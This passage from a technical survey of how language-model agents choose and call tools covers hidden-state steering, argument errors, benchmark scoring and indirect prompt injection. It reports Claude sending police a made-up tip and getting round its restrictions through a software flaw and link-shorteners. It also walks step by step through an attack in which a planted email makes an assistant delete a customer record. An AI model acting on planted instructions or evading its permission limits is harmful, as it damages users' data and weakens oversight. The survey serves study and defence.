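All these errors become visible only after the model has written a call. Wu and colleagues looked inside the model for its choice before it wrote the call. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. The last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt determines the first token of the answer.

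For each tool *i*, the researchers took two or three requests that call for it and recorded the hidden state **h** at the last token of each prompt. The average over these *n* requests is the tool vector:

**v**ᵢ = (1/*n*) Σⱼ **h**ᵢⱼ

To predict which tool a new request needs, they compared its hidden state with every tool vector and took the one that points in the most similar direction. To change the model's choice from tool *a* to tool *b*, they added part of the difference between the two vectors before the model wrote anything:

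**h** ← **h** + α(**v**_b − **v**_a)

The factor α sets the strength of the push and was 0.7 in the main test. The model's weights don't change, and the model writes the rest of the call normally.

The main test used 15 made-up tools, which form 210 ordered pairs, and requests that had not been used to compute the tool vectors. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering made the model name the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs, compared with at most 1% without steering. Steering with random vectors of the same length switched the call to the target tool in no more than three of the 210 pairs.

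Many of the failures come from the tools' names. Steering at the last layer affects only the first token of the answer, and four of the tools have names that begin with `get`, such as `get_weather` and `get_news`. Steering therefore can't switch the model's choice from one of these four to another, which rules out 12 pairs. From each of the other 11 tools, it can switch the choice to only one of the four, which rules out another 33. Steering succeeded on 72% to 99% of the remaining 165 pairs. It was less effective on real APIs, where it succeeded 31% to 53% of the time with newly worded requests.

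Steering at the last layer may only raise the score of the target's name, which would reveal little about how the model chooses. The researchers therefore removed the component that raises this score from the steering direction in three models. This almost eliminated the effect at the last layer, but 92% to 100% of the switches still happened with steering at a middle layer. At least part of the choice therefore forms before the model starts writing the name.

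### Could the hidden state serve as a warning?

An agent could compute the tool vectors in advance and ask the user to confirm whenever a request lies almost equally close to two of them. Wu and colleagues found that wrong calls were more likely in such cases on the benchmark BFCL. They measured the signal by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong call looks riskier than a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The signal scored 0.74 to 0.79 on the three models with enough errors to test, and the check added less than a tenth of a millisecond.

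These figures overstate how useful the signal would be. Nearly all the errors occurred in tool lists where at least two tools had example requests. Checking only whether a list meets that condition, without looking inside the model, predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Within those lists, the signal's AUROC was between 0.51 (about chance) and 0.63. The estimates also rest on only 10 to 19 errors per model. Since those errors made up 2% to 4% of the calls, a threshold low enough to catch most of them would probably interrupt many correct calls.

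Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each full tool name worked better, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.89, but scoring all the names took more than twice as long as processing the prompt. The researchers also tried correcting calls automatically, by switching those with the smallest gaps to the tool whose vector was closest, but this lowered accuracy in every model they tested.

The vectors may contain little information beyond what is in the request itself. On BFCL, a separate program that compared only the meaning of requests identified the right tool about as well as the hidden state did. On MetaTool, where the candidates are similar and a warning would be most valuable, the program did better than the hidden state for two of three models. For now, the method is more useful for studying tool choice than for safeguarding an agent. It also requires access to the hidden state,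 which developers who use a model through an API normally lack.

### Whether to call at all

Before an agent chooses a tool, it has to decide whether it needs one. It can get this wrong by searching the mailbox to answer a question about grammar, or by answering a question about today's email without searching. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, October 2026) studied this decision in seven models, mainly Qwen3-8B. That model begins every call with a special marker, so the researchers could tell from the first token of its answer whether it had decided to call a tool.

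The researchers found that changing a single verb could reverse the model's decision whether to call a tool. The model called its coding tool when asked to "write" a function but replied in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. They kept 500 pairs of prompts where the verb had this effect and compared the hidden states within 300 of them. As with the tool vectors, the average difference gave a direction that they could add or subtract. On 200 further pairs, adding it turned every text reply into a call, and subtracting it turned every call into a text reply.

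The obvious explanation would be that "write" triggers a call. The evidence points instead to a model that tends to call by default and to verbs like "discuss" that suppress the tendency. The researchers traced the default by removing parts of the prompt and measuring the probability of a call:

| Text that accompanies the request | Neutral request | Request to analyse |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool definitions and call format | 0.85 | 0.004 |
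| Role instructions and call format | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Call format only | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Role instructions and tool definitions | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |

Instructions on how to format a call are enough to make the model almost certain to produce one, whatever task the user requests. Tool definitions make the model respond to the wording of the request. However, the model did not make calls in response to empty messages or unrelated questions.

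The same direction also worked in longer customer-service sessions with 16 to 43 tools, though less often. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of the calls Qwen3-8B would have made, and adding it produced a call in 70% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. A random direction of the same size changed 1.5% of the calls and none of the text replies. Since Gong and colleagues selected their original prompts for the effect of the verb, these sessions are a better guide to how much the direction matters in practice.

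The researchers did not test whether the calls were appropriate, but their result suggests how wording could cause a missed call or an unnecessary one. "Discuss the complaints that Priya forwarded" needs a mailbox search, but the word "discuss" may lead the model to answer without one. The developer can allow for this by stating in the description of `search_emails` that the model should search before it discusses any message. An unnecessary call is more likely when the request is neutral and the prompt contains many instructions for calling tools.

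### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, an agent acted when it should have done nothing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, one of these pages was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the tip form.

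Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which Claude wrote of "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to use logins, open accounts, buy anything, enter personal data or send anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

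Claude therefore chose the wrong service and made up the tip's content. No restriction stopped it, and it treated a police tip line as a suitable place to practise. This mistake is easier to make with a browser than with a tool list, because the agent can use any form on the web as a service, and no developer has described when to use each one.

The tip appeared in a broader report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. In most of the other cases in the report, Claude met a restriction and worked around it, which Anthropic calls "persistence". Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, obtained data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages. Clearer descriptions or a better tool search would not have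 helped, because Claude had found what it was looking for but lacked permission to use it.

Anthropic groups the tip with other sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted. One of those cases looks more like a model breaking a restriction, because Fortune reports that the model submitted forms to a government website "instead of stopping before submission".

The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, almost three months later. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all these cases as minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company did not give the number of incidents or the share of test runs affected, so readers can't tell how often an agent makes either kind of error. Anthropic has changed its training to make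 such behaviour less likely. It has also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring software catches such actions reliably.

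## Right service, wrong arguments (from 2023)

An agent that picks the right tool still has to supply the arguments. In June 2023, OpenAI added function calling to its API, which let developers give the model a schema for each tool instead of explaining a format in prose. Schemas prevent many errors of form, but not mistakes like the mix-up between the two Priyas. It was reasonable to expect them to prevent most argument errors, because explicit contracts make conventional software more reliable by ruling out invalid requests, as Sigdel and Baral (2026) point out in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*.

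### What a schema can check

Developers call the host program's check of a finished call schema validation. Constrained decoding applies the schema earlier, while the model is writing:

1. The software that runs the model turns the schema into rules about which texts are allowed.
2. Before each token, it works out the set *A* of tokens that could still lead to a valid call.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
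4. It picks the next token from what remains.

If P(*w* | *x*) is the model's own probability for token *w* after the text *x*, the new probability of a token in *A* is

P′(*w* | *x*) = P(*w* | *x*) / Σ_{*v* ∈ *A*} P(*v* | *x*)

Suppose the office assistant is filling in a ticket's priority and gives "urgent" a probability of 70%, "high" 20%, "normal" 8% and "low" 2%. The schema doesn't allow "urgent", so "high" rises to 67%, "normal" to 27% and "low" to 7%. This stops the model from writing an invalid priority but doesn't help it choose the right one among the valid options.

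The same limit applies to the assistant's other calls:

| Fault | Example | Does the schema catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | `reply_email` with no `body` | Yes |
| Wrong type | `create_ticket` with a list as its `title` | Yes |
| Invented parameter | `search_emails(text="Priya printer")` | Yes |
| Name instead of an address | `recipient="Priya Nair"` | Only if it requires the form of an email address |
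| Nonexistent record | `customer_id="C-9999"` | No, but the database will probably return an error |
| Valid address of the wrong person | Priya Shah's address instead of Priya Nair's | No |

The last error is the most dangerous because the mail service accepts the call and reports success. Constrained decoding can even hide missing information, because it forces the model to write some string in the required recipient field. Without that constraint, a model that has no address for Priya might leave out the recipient, and validation would catch the omission.

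### Classifying the errors

*TOOLSCAN* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sorts errors in tool use into seven types. Its test has 150 requests in areas such as films, patents and weather, and human annotators recorded several acceptable ways to fulfil a request. The table gives the share of calls free of each error for GPT-4 and a small open model, Llama 3 8B.

| Error type | Meaning | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
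|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient API calls | The model stops before it has done everything the user asked | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Incorrect argument value | A value is wrong, or a required argument is missing | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Incorrect argument name | The model invents a parameter | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Incorrect argument type | For example, the text "True" instead of the logical value True | 0.93 | 0.49 |
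| Repeated API calls | The model makes exactly the same call again | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Incorrect function name | The model invents a tool | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Invalid format | The host program can't read the call | 1.00 | 0.71 |

These models are now old, but the classification is still useful. A program can detect an invented name, a wrong type or an unreadable format from the tool list alone, and ToolScan's feedback system does so before it runs a call. A program can't detect most wrong values this way. When a user asked for jokes about food, GPT-3.5 requested "workplace", a valid category that didn't match the request. Several models also left out optional arguments for sorting or limiting results, even when the request called for them.

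Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, looked only at arguments. Three annotators went through the runs of an agent based on the open model ToolLLaMA and refined their categories until they agreed almost perfectly. They ended up with five kinds of failure:

- Missing information: the model leaves out an argument that the task needs.
- Redundant information: it adds a restriction that the user never mentioned, such as a limit on the number of results.
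- Hallucinated name: it invents a parameter, such as `query` where the tool expects `q`.
- Task deviation: the value is acceptable to the tool but doesn't match the request.
- Specification mismatch: the value breaks the documentation's rules on type, range or format.

One request in the paper asks for search suggestions for Australia. The tool expects a country code, so passing "Australia" is a specification mismatch and makes the call fail. Passing "US" is a task deviation, because the tool accepts the code but returns suggestions for the wrong country.

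### Where wrong values come from

To find the causes, the researchers altered the text that agents read. They started with 600 runs for each of four models and changed the tool documentation, the user's request or the tool's results in 15 ways, which gave 9,000 altered runs per model. They then compared the arguments with those in the original, correct run. These are the failure rates for GPT-4o-mini, in percent:

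| What the researchers changed | Task deviation | Specification mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool documentation** | | |
| Removed parameter descriptions | 15.8 | 2.2 |
| Removed usage examples | 18.5 | 2.0 |
| Used another tool's descriptions | 26.0 | 4.5 |
| Swapped two descriptions | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| Changed the order of parameters | 19.0 | 2.3 |
| Gave the wrong data type | 49.0 | 24.0 |
| **User's request** | | |
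| Removed the first detail needed for an argument | 51.3 | 3.0 |
| Removed the last such detail | 50.5 | 3.3 |
| Replaced details with complicated phrases | 28.2 | 5.8 |
| Added similar but irrelevant details | 19.5 | 2.5 |
| **Tool's results** | | |
| Replaced field names with "Object_1" and so on | 19.3 | 2.3 |
| Added "ID_" to identifiers | 18.3 | 3.2 |
| Wrote field names in camel case | 20.2 | 1.3 |
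| Wrote field names with underscores | 19.3 | 1.5 |
| Corrupted the data format | 13.5 | 7.3 |

Task deviation is about 19% even with harmless changes, such as writing field names with underscores. Much of that is probably ordinary variation between runs, so only rates well above 19% are good evidence that a change matters. By that standard, a wrong data type and a missing detail in the request do by far the most damage. The damage from wrong types makes schema errors a particular concern, because a model that follows an incorrect schema will write incorrect arguments.

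When a request lacked a detail, the models often made up a value. GPT-4o-mini's values deviated from the task in about half of these runs, yet about 98% of its API calls still succeeded. The test makes this look somewhat worse than it would be in practice, because it allowed only one turn of conversation, so the agent couldn't ask the user for the missing detail. An office assistant that finds two people named Priya can and should ask which one the user means.

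By contrast, the rate of invented parameter names showed no clear link to the researchers' changes in any model, and it never exceeded 0.2% in GPT-4o-mini's runs. Xiong, Huang and colleagues therefore attribute these errors to the models' training. They recommend accurate type information, consistent result formats, and error messages with instructions for correcting the call. They also found that usage examples helped when a request lacked information.

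### Schemas against prose

In March 2026, Sigdel and Baral tested whether an agent does better with a schema than with a prose description of the same rules. They compared prose, a schema, and a schema with detailed error messages, generating all the documentation from one set of rules so that the versions contained the same information. The agent had to diagnose software faults from logs, settings and code, with a budget of 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. They ran each of eight tasks three times for every combination of condition and budget, making 288 runs, and excluded 12 because the model timed out.

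| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that break the rules | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that fail when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that don't help with the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The schema cut invalid calls by almost a third, but useless calls more than tripled. Part of that increase arose because only valid calls can count as useless, and many of the calls that the schema repaired were useless. The detailed error messages changed none of the averages.

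The experiment used one very small model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, which solved no tasks under any condition. The results therefore can't show whether schemas help a capable agent finish more tasks, or whether such an agent would make better use of the error messages.

### Recovering from an error

An argument error matters less if the agent notices it and tries again. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents do this. They cut off recorded runs partway through, added a faulty call and let the agent continue. The faulty call used the wrong tool, an empty argument, a wrong parameter name or a wrong value. The table shows how many percentage points each error took off the task completion rate for six of the nine models.

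| Model | Wrong tool | Empty argument | Wrong name | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4 | 11.7 | 15.4 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 4.6 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 20.3 |

Wrong values were the hardest error for most of the open models. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 recovered almost completely from an empty argument, while the 7-billion version lost 5.3 points. With a wrong value, they lost 13.0 and 13.6 points. The researchers observed that agents tended to accept the response to a faulty call and carry on. An empty argument usually produces an error message, but a wrong value can produce a normal-looking answer to the wrong question, which the agent can notice only by comparing the answer with the request.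 GPT-4o lost only 2.4 points, so models can learn to make this comparison.

Even a clear error message doesn't guarantee a better second attempt. Some of the smaller models in ToolScan kept repeating the same failed call. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines this repetition in small models using deliberately broken calls, such as one with the date written as "September 19, 2026" where the tool expects "2026-09-19".

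Trying again can also do harm. Suppose the office assistant calls `create_incident`, the service phones the engineer, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The assistant sees only a timeout, and if it repeats the request, the service phones the engineer again. But it would see the same timeout if the first request had never arrived, and then giving up would mean that nobody learns of the outage. Wang (2026) argues in *Callability Is Not Operability* that no amount of reasoning can guarantee the right choice here, because the agent can't tell the two cases apart.

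The service can prevent a repeated request from taking effect twice, for example by accepting an identifier with each request and ignoring a second request with the same identifier. Wang tested agents from three model families on tasks with simulated failures, changing only the interface. Protections of this kind reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points. Giving agents a way to check the outcome reduced false reports about it by 27.8 points, although this benefit varied greatly between models.

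### How benchmarks score a call

All of these experiments need a rule for deciding whether a call is right. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL, popularized one. Its scoring program parses the call into a syntax tree, with the function at the top and a branch for each argument, so that spacing and punctuation don't matter. As *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) describes the procedure, the program first checks the function's name, the parameters and the data types. Lists must be in the right order, and if a task needs several calls, one mistake fails them all. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, adopted syntax trees because the method easily extends to thousands of functions, none of which the program has to run.

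A second method is to run the call and check what comes back. This can give credit to differently written calls that produce the same result, but the functions have to work, and live services can change or go offline.

The third method checks the state of the system when the agent has finished. τ-bench, the customer-service test where the "#" in order numbers caused trouble, works this way. An agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a shop's or airline's rules and changes records in a database. The benchmark then checks whether the database is in the state the task requires, regardless of the steps the agent took.

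Each method can score the printer ticket incorrectly. If the answer key has the title "Third-floor printer jammed", a strict comparison rejects "Printer jam on floor 3". A check of the ticket database could accept either title, but it would miss an email to the wrong Priya unless it also covered outgoing mail.

Ghugarkar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *MAVEN*, object that comparing syntax trees may not capture whether a call makes sense in real use. This applies mostly to BFCL's single-call tests, since its multi-turn tests also track the system's state. Reference answers can also be wrong. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *LOOPTOOL*, trained a model on generated tool calls and used a second model to examine every mismatch between the trained model's call and the reference. The second model could label both calls correct or the reference faulty. They replaced any reference it labelled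 faulty with the trained model's call.

### Newer versions and recent scores

Both benchmarks have moved towards longer tasks. According to the BFCL team's software page, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, version 2 added data from companies and open-source contributors, version 3 added tasks with several turns and steps, and version 4 added web search, memory and sensitivity to format. Agentic tests make up 40% of the version 4 total and multi-turn tests 30%, according to a developer's *bfcl guide*, which takes the weights from the scoring code. Single calls on the original data count for 10%, single calls on the contributed data for another 10%, and recognising when no tool fits for the last 10%. τ²-bench lets the simulated customer, as well as the agent, act on the shared system, and τ³-bench, released in March 2026, extends the tests to knowledge and voice.

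*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most detailed recent results. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed between 61% and 94% of 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL version 3, depending on how it was set up to plan its work. It completed at most 51% of the 164 airline and retail tasks in τ³-bench. GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, so these figures don't mark the limit of what agents can do. But the same model's score on BFCL varied by 33 points between setups, so scores from different setups are a poor basis for comparison.

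Small changes to the test also affect scores. In *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-3B scored 63.7% on BFCL normally and 59.1% with typos. Training it to behave consistently across different interfaces raised these scores to 74.9% and 70.5%, but typos still lowered the score by about as much as before. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats resistance to such changes, including renamed parameters and different date formats, as a separate part of reliability.

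### How long a run stays executable

Checking only the final state can miss mistakes made along the way. Rezaeian and colleagues propose checking the first call of a run, then the first two calls, and so on. Each of these sequences is executable if every call in it uses an available tool, fits the schema, meets the tool's preconditions and refers only to values that exist at that point.

Suppose the office assistant searches the mailbox, opens a ticket, tries to reply to a message m-280 that doesn't exist, and then replies correctly to m-208. The first error comes at the third of four calls. The user gets the right result, but only half of the run was over before something went wrong. Over many runs, the researchers report the share with no invalid call at all (*q*) and the share of the remaining runs that still succeed (*r*). If *s* is the success rate of the runs without an invalid call,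 then

P(success) = *q* · *s* + (1 − *q*) · *r*

They compared four agent designs on each benchmark. With GPT-5.4 on BFCL, the results were:

| Agent design | Runs with no invalid call | Success after an invalid call | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and acts in turn | 69% | 0 of 61 runs | 61% |
| Writes a plan but need not follow it | 78% | 0 of 44 runs | 78% |
| Works from its plan | 47% | 88% of 106 runs | 94% |
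| Works from a plan that a model has checked | 94% | 0 of 12 runs | 94% |

The last two designs completed the same number of tasks, but the agent with the unchecked plan made an invalid call in more than half of its runs and usually recovered. In an extreme case, the open model Llama-4 Maverick completed 148 of 200 tasks with an unchecked plan, and 138 of those runs included an invalid call.

Whether this matters depends on the service. A rejected call often only wastes time, whereas an accepted call with a wrong value, such as an email to the wrong Priya, can do lasting damage, and the new measure doesn't detect such errors. Results on τ³-bench show how many failures it can miss. When GPT-5.4 alternated between reasoning and acting, it made no invalid call in 95% of its runs, yet no design completed more than 51% of the tasks. At least 44% of all the model's runs with this design must therefore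 have failed even though the system could execute every call.

Checking plans in advance also brought no consistent benefit on τ³-bench. In a separate comparison, a GPT-5.4 checker raised the share of runs without an invalid call by only 0.6 percentage points, well within the margin of error, and added about 40,700 tokens and three minutes per task. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that plans may go out of date as the customer responds. They did not test constrained decoding, which could have removed some of the invalid calls on BFCL but would not have caught a nonexistent record or an action taken too early.

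### Ten calls in a row

Small error rates compound across whole calls, just as they do across tool choices. An agent that gets 98% of its calls right will get ten in a row right about 82% of the time if its errors are independent (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817). To reach 90%, it would need to get about 99% of its calls right.

Real errors are not independent, partly because some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on nine tasks out of ten, but gets only 80% of its calls right on the tenth, where the documentation omits a rule. Its average is still 98% per call, but it now completes ten calls without an error about 91% of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰), because the errors are concentrated in a few tasks. The simple calculation would underestimate this agent's overall success rate and greatly overestimate its success on the tenth task, where only 11% of ten-call runs are free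 of errors.

Errors also cause further errors. *AgentPerturb* (2026) describes a case in which an agent had to calculate how much value a company would gain by buying another. The correct method takes the earnings multiple at which the buyer trades, subtracts the multiple paid for the target, and multiplies the difference by the target's earnings. The researchers deleted the buyer's multiple from the plan the agent had carried over from earlier in the conversation. The number still appeared twice in the documents, but the agent searched only for the earnings figure that its plan mentioned. Without the buyer's multiple, the calculation gives the purchase price instead of the gain.

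This kind of dependence doesn't necessarily change the chance of a flawless run. If each call has a 98% chance of being right when all the earlier ones were, the chance of ten right calls is 0.98¹⁰, whether or not the errors are independent. But dependence does affect how much damage follows the first mistake. If the office assistant picks the wrong Priya at the start, it may send her the reply, add her to the ticket and copy her on every update, and each of those calls will look consistent with the last.

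An agent can still correct a mistake and finish the task, but it can't take back an email. A developer who can check only some calls should therefore check the lookups that many later calls depend on and the calls that nobody can undo. The office assistant should confirm which Priya the user means before the first reply, and ask for approval before every `delete_customer` call.

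## Instructions hidden in what a service returns (from 2023)

The errors in the last two sections occurred without an attacker. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an outsider can cause such errors deliberately by planting text, like the toner advertisement in the first section. They named this attack indirect prompt injection. Earlier work on prompt injection had mostly assumed that the user was the attacker.

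### From an email to a deleted record

In the office assistant, the attack on the customer database runs as follows.

1. The attacker emails the company the toner advertisement, with the instruction to delete customer C-1042 in its last lines.
2. Days later, the user makes the request about the jammed printer, and the model rightly calls `search_emails(query="Priya printer")`.
3. The mail service returns the messages that match, including the advertisement. It has no reason to hold anything back.
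4. The host program adds the result to the prompt and sends everything to the model again.
5. The model computes the next call from the whole text. If it treats the attacker's lines as part of its job, `delete_customer(customer_id="C-1042")` becomes the most likely continuation.
6. The host program runs the call with the user's credentials, and the record is gone.
7. The model opens the ticket and replies to Priya. The user sees a finished request.

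In the notation of the first section, the attacker writes a part *z* of the result *r*ₜ, and *z* stays in the model's input for the rest of the run. The attacker wants a particular call *c*\* and looks for a *z* that makes P(*c*\* | *x*ₜ₊₁) high. The attacker usually can't see the rest of *x*ₜ₊₁, and so has to guess that the agent will read the message and has a tool that can do the intended damage.

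An attacker who changes only the recipient of the reply to Priya, for example by claiming that she has a new address, has to make fewer guesses because the user has already asked for a reply.

### What the 2023 demonstrations showed

Greshake and colleagues built a small assistant on GPT-4 that could search the web, read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes. In one demonstration, an incoming email made the assistant forward the same text to people in the address book, whose own assistants might read it and do the same. In another, the assistant saved part of the planted instructions in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to look at the notes, when it followed the instructions again.

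The researchers also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, by placing instructions on a web page where human visitors couldn't see them. In one test, the planted text led the chatbot to coax a name out of the researcher playing the user and offer a link containing that name. The text stated only the goal, and the model worked out how to persuade the user. Bing Chat normally ended the conversation when a user typed a prompt meant to make it break its rules, but such prompts worked when they came from a web page.

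These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it would succeed. The researchers had prepared the content that the assistant's tools returned. With GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, planted comments were much less effective in larger programs.

### InjecAgent and the next call

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, March 2024) was the first benchmark to test agents with tools against hidden instructions. It paired 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. In one, the user asks whether a dentist has good reviews, and one of the reviews contains an instruction to book an appointment.

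Each case begins after the agent has made the right call and received a result that the researchers wrote in advance. For 30 of the instructions, such as unlocking a door or transferring money, the attack succeeds if the agent then calls the attacker's tool. The other 32 require two calls, one to fetch private data and one to email it to the attacker.

Zhan and colleagues tested 30 agents, with and without an extra one-sentence command to put the planted instruction above everything else. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, counting only responses that their program could interpret.

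| Agent | Plain instruction | With the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, taught to use tools in its prompt | 23.6 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4, fine-tuned to call functions | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| GPT-3.5, taught to use tools in its prompt | 23.7 | 39.8 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned to call functions | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| Claude 2, taught to use tools in its prompt | 11.4 | 3.4 |

Agents that had learned tool use from their prompts were far easier to steer than fine-tuned ones. The two groups also received their tools in different formats, so training may not explain the whole difference. The extra sentence weakened the attack on Claude 2, perhaps by making it easier to recognise.

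Once the prompted GPT-4 agent had fetched the private data, it sent the data in 97.7% of cases. A safeguard therefore can't rely on the model stopping after the first bad call.

InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent completes the user's request. An agent that did nothing at all would look perfectly secure.

### AgentDojo and its three measures

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on complete tasks in working simulations of an office suite, the chat service Slack, a bank and a travel agency, with about 70 tools. Some tasks take up to 18 calls. The researchers wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and combined them within each simulation into 629 cases. They put the attack text where an outsider could realistically place it, such as the body of an email.

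As in τ-bench, ordinary code checks the final state of the simulation, for example whether money has left the account. The researchers decided against using a model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

Let *U* be the set of user tasks and *S* the set of cases, each a pair of a user task *u* and an attacker goal *i*. The expression **1**[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. AgentDojo then has three measures:

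Benign utility = (1/|*U*|) Σ_{*u* ∈ *U*} **1**[agent solves *u* with nothing planted]

Utility under attack = (1/|*S*|) Σ_{(*u*,*i*) ∈ *S*} **1**[agent solves *u* and does nothing harmful]

Targeted attack success rate = (1/|*S*|) Σ_{(*u*,*i*) ∈ *S*} **1**[agent achieves *i*]

The last two need not add up to 1. If the office assistant reads the toner advertisement, deletes nothing and never deals with the printer, the attack fails, but so does the user's request. Most models in the original tests lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility under attack.

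GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 45.8% of cases when the planted text used no names. The rate rose only to 47.7% when the text correctly named both the model and the user, and fell to about 23% when either name was wrong. In the Slack simulation, where outsiders control much of what the tools return, the success rate reached 92%. One travel goal, which required both booking an expensive hotel and emailing the user's personal details, never succeeded. More capable models were often easier to attack, since weak ones tended to fail at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

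Debenedetti and colleagues also had GPT-4o pick the tools it needed before it read any outside text, then blocked its access to the others. This lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. The restriction can't help when the user's task and the attack need the same tools, as they did in 17% of the cases. The false address for Priya is an attack of this kind, because the assistant needs `reply_email` anyway.

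AgentDojo is still in use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for instance, ran 13 models from six providers through AgentDojo's four simulations.

### An audit of the measurements

In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (September 2026), the independent researcher Shaw questioned whether tests of this kind measure what they are supposed to. Shaw examined one unnamed benchmark and the software that runs it, and found four faults, none of which produced an obviously wrong number.

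| Fault | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attack text never reached the agent | The software planted it only if a free-text field matched one of four fixed phrases | 39 of 43 attack texts missing |
| Scoring by tool name | Any call to the attacker's chosen tool counted as a successful attack | 21.7% attack success instead of 1.2% |
| The agent's own failures counted against the safeguard | Tasks referred to files that didn't exist, and some models couldn't call tools | 10.3% false rejections instead of 6.7% |
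| No record of single runs | The software saved only overall percentages | Nobody could recheck the results |

Scoring by tool name gives wrong results when the user's task needs the same tool as the attack. Suppose the user asks the office assistant to remove customer C-2210, and an email contains an instruction to remove C-1042. If the assistant ignores the email and deletes only C-2210, the scorer still records a successful attack because the assistant called `delete_customer`.

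Shaw's corrected formula uses the arguments too. Let *S*ₐ be the set of attack cases, *C*(*s*) the calls that the host program executed in case *s*, and *G*ₛ a condition that describes the attacker's goal. The attack success rate (ASR) is

ASR = (1/|*S*ₐ|) Σ_{*s* ∈ *S*ₐ} **1**[*G*ₛ(*C*(*s*))] × 100%

In the example, *G*ₛ holds only if a single executed call has both the name `delete_customer` and the argument C-1042. Shaw applied both rules to the same 258 recorded runs and counted 56 successful attacks when scoring by name and 3 when scoring by arguments.

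InjecAgent also checks whether the agent calls the attacker's tool, but the fault probably matters less there. The user's request in each case needs only one tool, which the agent has already used, so the agent has little reason to call the attacker's tool unless it is following the injected instructions. AgentDojo avoids the problem by checking the state of the simulation.

### From 62.8% to zero

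The audited benchmark had reported that 62.8% of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, succeeded. With Shaw's software, the corrected result was 0 of 43. The model read the planted text in 41 of those cases and finished the legitimate part of the task 72% of the time, so it wasn't simply failing to act.

The two tests differ in their attacks as well as their scoring, however. The old test mostly repeated one crude piece of default text in place of the missing attacks, while the new one delivered 43 subtler attacks that often needed several steps. A model might resist these and still fall for something blunter. Shaw makes the same point and doesn't claim that the model is safe.

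To prevent such faults, Shaw's software will not start if the attack text has no valid place in the simulated files, emails or database, or if the user's task would never lead the agent to read it. The software also saves every call with its arguments. A separate test of ten trivial tasks checks whether a model can use tools at all. qwen2.5-coder:7b failed all ten, so Shaw lists its security as unmeasurable. gemma4:12b passed all ten, although an earlier report had described it as unable to use tools.

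### Three safeguards compared

Shaw then used the corrected software to compare three safeguards that inspect or restrict calls before the host program runs them:

- A type checker applies fixed rules to the arguments. It rejects destructive database commands, file paths that lead outside the permitted folder and unapproved addresses.
- A capability router works out what the user's request needs and gives the agent only those tools.
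- A judge model compares each proposed call with the user's original request, and then allows or blocks it.

The agent ran on gpt-5.6-terra, a recent OpenAI model, and faced 43 attacks and 52 legitimate tasks.

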